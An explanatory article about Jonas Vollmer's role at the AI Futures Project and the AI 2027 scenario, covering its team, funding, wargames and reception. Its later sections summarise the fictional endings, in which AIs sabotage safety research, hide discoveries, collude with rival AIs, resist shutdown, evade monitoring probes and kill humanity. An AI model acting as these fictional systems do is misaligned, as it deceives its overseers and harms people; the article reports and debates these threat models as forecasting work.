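# Jonas Vollmer and the launch of AI 2027

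## Vollmer's job and the team that launched AI 2027

Jonas Vollmer was chief operating officer (COO) of the AI Futures Project when it published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario about how artificial intelligence might develop over the next few years. The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit that forecasts how advanced AI will develop and is funded by donations and grants. Its founder and executive director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Vollmer handled communications and operations. He did not write the scenario, and its forecasts are his colleagues' work.

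Several terms come up constantly in arguments about AI 2027. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that follows when AI takes over improving AI, since each better system is better at building the next. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, so someone with "short timelines" expects it soon.

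In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. China, which has stolen a copy of the company's AI, is a few months behind. The story splits into two endings after signs appear that OpenBrain's AI is misaligned. In one, the company races on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down long enough to make its AI safe.

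### Vollmer's career

Vollmer ran charities before he took the job. He writes as Jonas V on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career. His profile there lists a first degree in medicine and a master's in economics. It also says he used to run EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on as grants, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which he co-founded. The center's staff research how to prevent "s-risks", futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale, and try to build a community of people who care about preventing them. Kokotajlo also worked there before he went to OpenAI, according to his biography on the AI Futures Project's blog, but neither man's biography gives dates that would show whether they overlapped.

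He then co-founded the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to exceptional students and studied how to find them. The funding proposal that Vollmer (2025) posted as *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team* credits him with 11 years of founding and leading AI safety nonprofits, which would mean he started in about 2014. "AI safety" is a loose description of a scholarship programme, but how long he has managed nonprofits is what matters for a COO.

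Alongside his job at the AI Futures Project, Vollmer helped to manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. According to the EA Forum, it aims to reduce the risks of catastrophic conflict and of AI misuse by malevolent people, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. It made about $30 million in grants in 2025, and has previously funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. Macroscopic was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under an earlier name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, it took part in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million from all investors together, according to the EA Forum. Vollmer's biography mentions only that he helps to manage the fund, not whether he chose the investment.

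### Who did what

The scenario has five listed authors. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues are, in full, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander.

Kokotajlo's reputation is a large part of why the project exists. In 2021 he wrote a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that tried to predict the next five years of AI. Alexander joked in *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post for the launch, that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed the misses. American limits on chip exports to China, for instance, came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and the predicted rise in AI-made propaganda had not happened. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his 2021 post. While he was there he could not speculate freely in public, and the sequel he had promised, about 2027 and beyond, did not appear. He broke with the company in 2024 and set up the AI Futures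 Project to write it.

Of the other three researchers, Lifland specialised in predicting what AI systems would be able to do, and at the time he ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and had worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He focused on AI policy and the goals that AIs might acquire. Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard and forecast the production and use of AI chips.

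In August 2026, on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland described a messier and probably more accurate division of work than the official job descriptions. He said he had written a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and from then on all three discussed and worked on nearly every part of the scenario. Kokotajlo had the overall vision and contributed much of the high-level story. Towards the end, Larsen did much of the drafting, while Lifland turned to forecasting when the main milestones would arrive and how quickly one would follow another. Dean, who worked part-time for most of the project, forecast computing power and security and helped write the matching parts of the story.

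Alexander writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten. He began volunteering part-time in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander spent much less time on the scenario than any of the others but was "probably a very large contributor to the success". Alexander himself disclaimed credit for the forecast and for most of the writing and publicity.

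Lifland did not mention Vollmer in that answer, but the question was mostly about who worked on the text, so his answer does not conflict with the team's published credits. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page attributes the content of the scenario and both endings to Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean. It credits Vollmer with giving feedback throughout, helping to run the project's tabletop exercises and helping to build the website. Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs the discussion site LessWrong, designed the website and did most of the building.

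Apart from those credits, Vollmer's visible work was administrative. He posted the funding proposal on Manifund, a charity fundraising site, and thanked donors and answered suggestions in the comments. When a donor's second gift didn't appear on the AI Futures Project's fundraising page, the donor contacted him about it. It is less clear how he and Alexander, who also did some publicity, divided the work of promoting the scenario. Vollmer's job description included communications, but that alone is not enough to credit him with the press coverage.

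### From first draft to launch

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to work through, step by step, what an AI takeover would look like, because plenty of people had said one might happen but hardly anyone had done this. A concrete story would give readers something definite to disagree with, and it might feel more real to them than an abstract argument.

The team developed the scenario alongside five research supplements, which cover timelines, the speed of progress after the first milestones, computing power, the goals of AIs, and security. Much of the computing forecast was ready early, and the team used its numbers in the story more or less directly. For the AIs' goals, the authors listed hypotheses and wrote the one they thought most likely into the plot, although Lifland recalled giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. The forecasts of timelines and the speed of progress came later. They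 influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained reasoning that had already shaped the story, partly because moving the whole plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

The team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises that Vollmer helped to run while it was writing the scenario. In these role-plays, which last about four hours, players act as governments, companies and AIs in an AGI crisis, and hundreds of different people took part. The game opens in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built an AI that outdoes its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project picked that moment because it was the last one in the story that felt to the team "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, major governments might consider extreme moves, and the exercises let the team watch many different groups try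 to work out what those moves would be.

The team had a full draft in December 2024 and spent the following months revising it in response to comments. Hundreds of people reviewed it, and about 80 agreed to be thanked by name on the website. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims. The people listed read a draft and commented on it, but did not necessarily agree with it. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas early on, wrote an alternative branch of the story.

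The narrative was the most heavily reviewed part of AI 2027. The timelines forecast, which later drew the most technical criticism, received much less scrutiny. Late readers also received the write-up of the forecast, but the team later said that almost none of them looked at it. A few forecasters from FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, did work on the forecast, but the team mainly wanted them to estimate the numbers that went into the model and did not specifically ask them whether the model was sensible.

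Austin Chen, who approved the team's proposal on Manifund, wrote in a comment there that he had seen a preview and come away "a bit unimpressed". He thought the writing and site design suffered because too many people had worked on them. But he gave $5,000 of his own money, and in the same comment he praised the polish of the launched version and the team's willingness to show people something rough and then improve it. His comment also addressed Vollmer's side of the organisation. The core team was heavy on researchers and relied on talented outsiders for presentation: Alexander for the prose, Habryka for the website, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel for a podcast audience. Chen wrote that this seemed to be working, but he guessed that hiring people who could make good material for a wide audience would help more than hiring another researcher.

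The launch relied on those outsiders. Alexander introduced the scenario to his readers and went on Patel's podcast with Kokotajlo. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he hoped his own celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. His post introduced each member of the team, describing Vollmer as a venture capitalist at Macroscopic Ventures, and did not mention the COO job. Alexander called the fund's early stake in Anthropic, a company by then worth $60 billion, a more practical form of successful AI forecasting.

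The AI Futures Project invited readers of the website to criticize the scenario. It offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on a forecast important enough that they would have written the story substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Readers who disagreed with a forecast could propose a bet.

### Vollmer's later absence from the team page

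On 8 February 2026, ten months after the launch, the AI Futures Project's about page still listed Vollmer as COO, responsible for communications and operations. By 7 September 2026, the project's home page named a core team of seven without him, and on 4 December 2026 its fuller team page didn't list him either.

Neither Vollmer nor the project seems to have announced his departure, so the exact date and reason are unknown. The only clue from the months in between is that he filed a final report on the project's Manifund grant in about July 2026, the month the AI Futures Project released its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. But the grant page had been in his name from the start, so he might have filed the report even if he had already left.

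Two people now do the work that Vollmer used to do. Lauren Mangla, the managing director, works on communications, media relations, hiring and tabletop exercises, and manages the operations team. She came from Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, leads operations and helps with communications. She previously built and managed operations systems at EA Funds and the Atlas Fellowship, two organisations that Vollmer had helped to run.

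## What Vollmer said the project was for, and whom it reached

The fullest public account of the AI Futures Project's aims is the funding proposal Vollmer posted on Manifund in spring 2025, shortly after the launch. The proposal uses "we" throughout and gives the whole team's opinions, though Vollmer made the request for money.

### Why write a scenario

The team wrote that AGI might come within a few years, that society wasn't ready for it, and that many influential people were barely paying attention. Hundreds of others were already trying to make AGI go well through technical research, work with governments, or legislation such as SB 1047, a California safety bill for large AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. But the team thought these people often made "foreseeable mistakes" because they lacked a detailed picture of how AGI might unfold.

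The proposal gives two examples of such mistakes. The first is underestimating internal deployment, in which an AI company uses its best systems for its own work, possibly long before it sells them. The second is paying too little attention to the US executive branch. The team gave each only a phrase, but the scenario suggests what they meant. OpenBrain's progress comes from AIs doing research inside the company, so anyone who judged AI by the products on sale would be badly out of date. The crisis also moves too fast for ordinary lawmaking, so the president and presidential advisers make most of the government's decisions.

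The proposed remedy was "high-quality, full-stack futurism", with AI 2027 as the example. "High-quality" meant informed guesses based on long thought, trends, detailed spreadsheets, industry rumours, conversations with experts and tabletop exercises. "Full-stack" meant forecasting the whole situation. The team wanted to cover not only computing power and test scores, which plenty of forecasters extrapolate, but also what AIs would do in the world, whether their makers would manage to align them, how quickly progress would speed up and how rival countries would react. The team would then work out recommendations and take them, along with the forecasts, to AI companies, policymakers and the public.

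This argument is weakest where it assumes that detail brings understanding. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole, so someone who absorbs one vivid scenario could end up preparing for the wrong future. Lifland acknowledged this trade-off to AXRP. He said that a vague forecast is more likely to be right, but that working through specific hypotheses is still valuable, even when they are unlikely.

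He also described a less obvious difficulty, which is that a story built only from likely steps is too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, a writer who always picks the likeliest next event will never include anything extraordinary, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably still had too few wild events, though each one added would have given critics something easy to attack.

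By October 2025 the team had another argument for scenarios. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), they wrote that many policy proposals for AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. Lifland similarly told AXRP that several people had called for international treaties or even drafted them, but that writing a scenario forced the team to work out all the rules and what each party would be trying to do. This seems a stronger case than the one in the funding proposal, because a plausible story can show a policy's supporters its weaknesses even if the story doesn't come true.

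### The tabletop exercises

The team planned to try different activities from April to June 2025 and then pursue the most promising. The proposal gave each activity a probability of becoming a priority in the second half of the year, meaning that it would take up at least one full-time person's work. Tabletop exercises were listed first, at 50–75%.

These four-hour role-plays have 8 to 14 players. One might play the US president, another China and another the chief executive of the leading AI company. Players try to do what their character would do, which may be very different from what they themselves think is wise. The role-plays are meant to let officials and company employees practice the decisions of an AGI crisis before they have to make them.

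The team reported having run about 35 exercises, though elsewhere in the same proposal the figure is about 30. It said demand had spread entirely by word of mouth. With 8 to 14 players each, 35 exercises would have had 280 to 490 places, though some people may have played more than once. In May 2025 the team meant to run several exercises in Washington for senior officials. If those went well, it might reach hundreds of people there by the end of the year.

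There seems to be no public count of how many officials eventually played, but the exercises did continue. The AI Futures Project's current team page lists them as part of Lauren Mangla's job, and the project's donation page, updated since July 2026, still describes exercises for decision-makers as work in progress.

Austin Chen of Manifund hadn't played, but he understood that each exercise needed an expert facilitator in the room, which made it expensive to run. He suggested automating it as a web game with language models, or selling it as a board game. Vollmer replied that this was "on our roadmap as a thing we might work on", and listed three versions: an online game for human players, an online game run by language models, and a board game that people could order.

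The team's LessWrong post *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, published before September 2025, advertised for a developer who knew both game design and the risks of AGI. Language models could play the other characters, so the game wouldn't need a facilitator, and the team eventually wanted "millions of people" to play. It expected the online game to look and feel very different from the original but convey similar content. One commenter urged the team to design for any mix of humans and AIs from the start, because a single-player game would be hard to convert later.

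None of the three versions seems to have come out by December 2026. That matters for the project's reach because a few hundred places is a small number for preparing a society, though it could be plenty if the right officials fill them.

Other organisations also offered such games. RAND, a large American policy research institute, has run hundreds of AGI crisis simulations for policymakers, company leaders and others, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. An official who now takes AGI more seriously may therefore have played another organisation's game, or several. There is also a precedent for learning from such exercises. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes recurring patterns in another AI role-play, Intelligence Rising, drawing on the experience of people who had facilitated 43 games of it over four years.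 Vollmer's team had said its blog would cover the results of its own exercises, but none of the blog's headlines from January to November 2026 mentions them.

### What became of the other plans

Three more activities had odds of 50–75%. The first was an "endorsed" ending to AI 2027, in which the US executive branch responds wisely to AGI. Its supplements would describe the government's options in more detail and serve as a playbook. The team was working on a first version in spring 2025. By October that year, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* described the next big project as a new scenario about how the US government should act, with a policy playbook to argue for the recommendations. The scenario came out as a separate publication, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, more than a year after the proposal.

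The second was frequent blog posts on forecast updates, near-term policy ideas and similar topics. The AI Futures Project published 11 posts from January to October 2026 and three more in the first 18 days of November. Overall, that is about one every three weeks, with none in March, May or September. This is less often than "frequent" suggests, although several of the posts report substantial research. The proposal had also promised contributions from Scott Alexander, but his name isn't on any of the 11 posts up to October.

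The third was policy and media work, where the team planned only to keep answering requests from influential policymakers and media outlets. Most of the requests were for Kokotajlo. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in May 2025 and published the transcript as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Ian Bremmer discussed the scenario with him on the GZERO World podcast, as described in GZERO Media's *OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo on superintelligence and existential risk of AI*. In 2026 he discussed the new scenario on a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security. On 30 September 2026 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Vollmer was responsible for communications when the first of these interviews took place, but it isn't clear which, if any, he arranged.

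The team gave odds of 25–50% each to writing further endings to AI 2027, improving its forecasts, and doing something not on the list. It was especially keen on an ending with longer timelines, to show that it wasn't confident of AGI by 2027 or soon after. That ending doesn't seem to have appeared. Lifland told AXRP that since AI 2027 the team had mainly worked on a new forecasting model and the new scenario, in which AGI would probably arrive in roughly 2030. The later date therefore reached readers in a separate scenario, more than a year after the launch. The team worked far more on its forecasts than the odds suggested, releasing a new model in December 2025 and several updates in 2026.

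All four of the likelier activities went ahead in some form, while odds of 50–75% would imply that two or three would become priorities. This comparison is rough because the team hasn't published how its staff divided their time in late 2025, so outsiders can't tell which activities met the test of one full-time person.

### The money and the donors' doubts

The team wanted between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to operate until the end of 2026 and make up to five job offers. If the lower figure covered only existing staff, each new hire would have added about $560,000 over roughly a year and a half. Donors were to see their gifts as a bet on the team and its general type of work, since the list of activities might change.

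In September 2025 Vollmer announced a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The total of $4.49 million was close to the top of the range, and he wrote that most of the funding gap was filled. The fund would also match the next $500,000 in donations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the advice of outside evaluators to recommend which grants Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, should make. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which is more than Vollmer's figure but consistent with it. The total includes the $500,000 matching pledge and $95,000 that the fund had awarded before the round ended, and subtracting both leaves exactly $1.44 million. No organisation on the published list received a larger recommendation. The main panel of evaluators recommended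 most of the money, $1.53 million, and a panel focused on fairness recommended none.

The Manifund page raised very little compared with these sums. Donations on Vollmer's account there total about $44,000, against a goal of $500,000. Chen had expected large funders to pay for the project, but argued that independent gifts were still worth having because they diversified its income. But the AI Futures Project still gets most of its funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

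Some of the most useful criticism came from donors. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who also distributes grants through Manifund, gave $5,000. He expected AI to progress substantially more slowly than in the scenario, but found it "scarily plausible". He thought the team could plausibly win the attention of the public and policymakers, but he would have been much more optimistic about this if it had hired someone with substantial policy or lobbying experience. Vollmer thanked him but didn't address this. The proposal mentioned unnamed advisers with policy and communications experience, whom the team consulted before highly consequential decisions. The staff member who came closest to having the experience Nanda wanted was Thomas Larsen, who had founded an advocacy group.

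Later hiring met Chen's wish for staff who could make material for a wide audience better than it met Nanda's concern. Between February and December 2026, the team page gained three names: Brendan Halstead, a researcher, and Mangla and Nicole Sanna, who both work on communications among other things. Neither Mangla nor Sanna is primarily a writer, so the project may still need outside help like Alexander's. The page doesn't mention a lobbying background for any of the three, although Sanna has a master's degree in public policy and Mangla has held internships in New York City policy and government.

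### What the audience figures can show

According to the proposal, the website's audience was about a million unique visitors. When 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, interviewed Kokotajlo, it gave a similar figure for the first few weeks and said that video adaptations had also received millions of views. Lifland told AXRP that the response was larger than the team's median expectation and perhaps at his 90th percentile, meaning that he would have given about a one-in-ten chance of a larger one.

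These are large numbers for a long text about AI forecasting, and they show that the scenario reached far beyond the small group of people already working on AI risk. They don't measure how many visitors read it or believed it. In spring 2025 the blog had 5,000 subscribers, whom the team attributed to AI 2027, or one for every 200 visitors to the site. Subscribing takes more commitment than reading a single story, so the number of readers must lie between the subscriber and visitor counts, probably far from both.

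In a 2025 discussion on the EA Forum, someone suggested that some reviewers of AI 2027 had seen only parts of it. Vollmer, posting as Jonas_, replied in one of his few public comments on the scenario. He said that Gary Marcus had received the full draft, including all the background research, so it would be more accurate to say that Marcus "only read bits of it".

Influence on decisions is even harder to measure. Two people, out of perhaps several hundred players, told the team that a tabletop exercise had led them to shift their career path, but they might have done so anyway. A survey of players before the game and again a few months later, asking what they had done differently, would have been much more informative.

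The proposal also named well-known people who had reacted positively. It listed Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as having views similar to the team's, and the policy writer Dean Ball as having dissimilar ones. Ball's reaction is the most informative of the three, since Bengio already shared much of the team's outlook and had commented on a draft.

Nanda's comment is better evidence for the proposal's actual argument. He wrote that the scenario had made his thinking more concrete and drawn his attention to questions such as whether an AI will try to align its successor with its own goals. He already worked on AI safety, and a detailed story had improved his picture of the problem, as the team had hoped. Another donor, Chris Prichard, who gave $15,000, found it much easier to talk concretely about AI with friends, family and colleagues. Both men liked the project enough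 to fund it, so they can't represent readers in general.

Kokotajlo's Senate testimony is the clearest sign of access to officials. It came almost 18 months after AI 2027 and nearly three months after the second scenario, when rapid AI progress would have interested senators anyway. It is unclear how much the original scenario contributed to the invitation.

Lifland thought that people who came to AI safety through AI 2027 probably had a clearer idea of the danger than if they had come by another route. But he was disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario, especially given the attention it received. There were some thoughtful responses and useful criticisms of the forecasts, but the alternative scenarios readers submitted were less exciting than the team had hoped.

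## The race and slowdown endings, and the objections to them

The two endings of AI 2027 share the same story until October 2027, when a committee at OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. Most of the earlier plot explains why the evidence against the AI is unclear and why stopping seems to have serious drawbacks.

### How the story reaches the vote

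*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. They are unreliable and the best ones are expensive, but agents that specialise in coding and research are already useful to professionals. A company called OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can speed up its own research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, so the company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. Algorithmic progress, which means better training methods, makes up about half of all AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power.

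In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is about six months behind. Its government starts merging the country's AI research into a collective led by the company DeepCent, while its spies prepare to steal an American model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In February 2027 the spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy 4% of the file from each, and finish in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. From then on, anyone who wants OpenBrain to slow down has to explain why China wouldn't overtake it.

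The next model, Agent-3, appears in March 2027 and is much harder to supervise. It relies on two breakthroughs. The first lets it reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", instead of in written English. The second is a training loop in which a model uses extra computing power to reach better answers, a new model learns to reach the same answers with less, and the process repeats. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster, because coding isn't the only bottleneck. AI 2027 acknowledges that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

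The misalignment comes from training. OpenBrain mostly rewards its models for succeeding at difficult tasks and can check their honesty only in a few narrow areas. Elsewhere, a model that merely seems honest scores as well as one that is. Agent-3 flatters people and hides its failures, but plotting against the company begins only with Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its goals are roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, so it plans to build a successor that will serve those goals.

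The safety team has two main clues. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when noise disrupts its workings, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting signs of deception and AI takeover. But the probes give false alarms, and neither clue is proof. After a whistleblower gives the team's memo to The New York Times, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. By then, DeepCent is only two months behind.

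### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. This vote leads to extinction, although people get another chance in November, when China's leader, frightened by the case that the AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US president why they should stop when they are winning, and the president agrees.

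Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving good advice. Senior officials come to depend on it, and the older AIs that should be monitoring it are either obsolete or colluding with it. AI 2027 suggests that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries then set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.

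In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to help everyone flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs and now has no rival. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of the expanding robot economy, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

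### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so they have to communicate in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after it emerges that the model had mostly worked out how to understand an AI's inner workings and had hidden this in order to control its successor.

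The company then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. The researchers don't train this reasoning to look good, since that could teach the model to hide its real thoughts. Safer-1 is still misaligned, and it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. But people can read its plans, so it can't carry out a plot. By comparing its thoughts with the goals they intended, the researchers find a better training method and use it to make Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 helps them oversee a more capable Safer-3, which designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

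OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of these safety measures. To protect the company, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. Diplomats consider a treaty, and engineers think tamper-resistant monitors on chips could verify one, but neither government trusts the other enough. In February 2028 the president chooses a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose".

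The AIs eventually make a bargain that averts war. China's DeepCent-2, which is misaligned and cares nothing for China, secretly offers to betray the country to Safer-4 in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs design a public treaty that both governments like, under which new chips will run only an AI that enforces the treaty. This mechanism also serves their secret bargain. Safer-4 tells the White House about both agreements, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the treaty. Around 2030, the AIs help bring about a bloodless coup in China, and many countries join a world government under obvious American control.

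In the slowdown ending, humanity survives, but the Oversight Committee controls the AIs. The committee has perhaps ten to twenty members, all technology executives or government officials, including the president. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot against the rest, but nobody outside the committee has comparable power. AI 2027 describes how the committee might give up its control to Congress and then the public, and how it might keep it for good, and treats both outcomes as plausible.

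### What the authors meant by the endings

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that version and repeated the process, which produced the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. It took several attempts, and they found it harder because they were steering a bad situation towards a good result.

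AI 2027 presents the race ending as what its authors found most plausible, and the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humans would most likely stay in control, if they did. The authors say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easy alignment will be. They recommend neither ending. They endorse the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but don't endorse many of the later decisions in either branch. In a footnote, they say they hope that what they depict won't happen.

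*Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a series in which staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own views, is harsher about the hopeful slowdown ending. It calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles", though it accepts that the AI 2027 team never meant the slowdown ending to be realistic. The essay argues that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, so it would know that a committee might shut it down and would escape from its datacentres beforehand. It also argues that political leaders would probably ask for better oversight of the AI they had, when they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI.

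Another reader asked a similar question about the committee cutting off the shared memory, since Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and might notice the preparations. One of the scenario's authors called this a good objection, but replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and less skilled at office politics, and that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. But if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, the race ending would follow. That is a reasonable defence of the scenario as a whole, though it makes the slowdown less likely.

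### Buterin on whether defences would keep up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the race ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thought superhuman AI would probably take longer than the scenario suggests, but his main argument doesn't depend on that. He argued that the scenario lets the leading AI acquire almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves. Yet the scenario's own graphics show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argued that a world with such cures would also have much better protection against disease.

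Buterin estimated that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, which he thought would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that detect unknown viruses would make a silent worldwide epidemic much harder to start. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and lamps in buildings. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that was already powerful, if they gave an attack a good chance of partly failing.

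He argued similarly that software developers could defend against hacking by using superhuman bug-finders to fix flaws before releasing their code, and that a person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could have another AI, loyal to that person, point out the manipulation. He added that these defences would require local authorities to control physical security independently of Consensus-1, and that Consensus-1 must not be able to disable everyone's systems at once or persuade people that they needn't defend themselves.

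AI 2027 partly answers this, since none of those conditions holds by 2030 in its plot. The American and Chinese AIs have merged their interests, so there is no independent second-strongest AI to install the filters. Consensus-1 has governments and the media under its influence, and it waits until it is very likely to succeed. The bioweapon may not matter much. The MIRI essay's author thought a superintelligence in that position could replace or kill people in other ways, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this seemed plausible too.

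Buterin's argument is stronger for the years before the merger, when several companies and countries might still have capable AIs of their own. He considers a single dominant AI dangerous even if its makers mean well, because nobody else could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. He still supports slowing down, alignment work and treaties on advanced hardware. But he thinks the race to beat China makes things worse, and he wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. The slowdown ending does nearly the opposite by putting half the world's AI computing power in one company.

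### One company or several close rivals

OpenBrain represents whichever American company is ahead, and the scenario puts its competitors three to nine months behind. MIRI's essay called this "very wrong". It argued that the leading companies were already close together, that OpenAI had lost its once clear lead, and that ideas would keep leaking between companies as staff changed jobs, talked at parties and published results.

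This affects both endings. With several companies a few weeks apart, a committee at one of them can't stop the race by itself, and a company that goes back to an older model immediately loses its lead. The slowdown ending avoids this problem by having the government close the rival projects. The MIRI essay predicted that if only one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and that if both did, determined developers would take their models elsewhere. It considered only a global moratorium likely to work, but extremely hard to achieve.

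Kokotajlo partly conceded the point. He said that the team's tabletop exercises did treat the companies separately, and that over the previous six months he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess, because one company would probably regain a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

AI Futures Project later took up two of the MIRI essay's main objections in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Because several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, the scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. It also explores what happens if Agent-4 resists being shut down. But it is a separate story and doesn't change the endings that most readers know.

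Vollmer wrote none of these replies, but Kokotajlo mentioned him in one. When the MIRI essay referred to AI 2027 as Kokotajlo's scenario, Kokotajlo named the other four authors and added that Vollmer had "worked for months to help make it happen" and had given detailed comments.

### Whether the story encourages an arms race

The blogger SE Gyges objected to the story's effect on readers in power, arguing that people treat AI 2027 as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and come away worried about China. Gyges thought the thriller plot about spies and stolen weights overwhelmed the message about safety. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only American AI becomes safe, so, on this reading, making AI safe and making sure America wins start to look like the same goal. Gyges also thought the hopeful ending helped the leading company, which Gyges took to be OpenAI, because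 in it the government shuts down the company's competitors and sells it their computing power.

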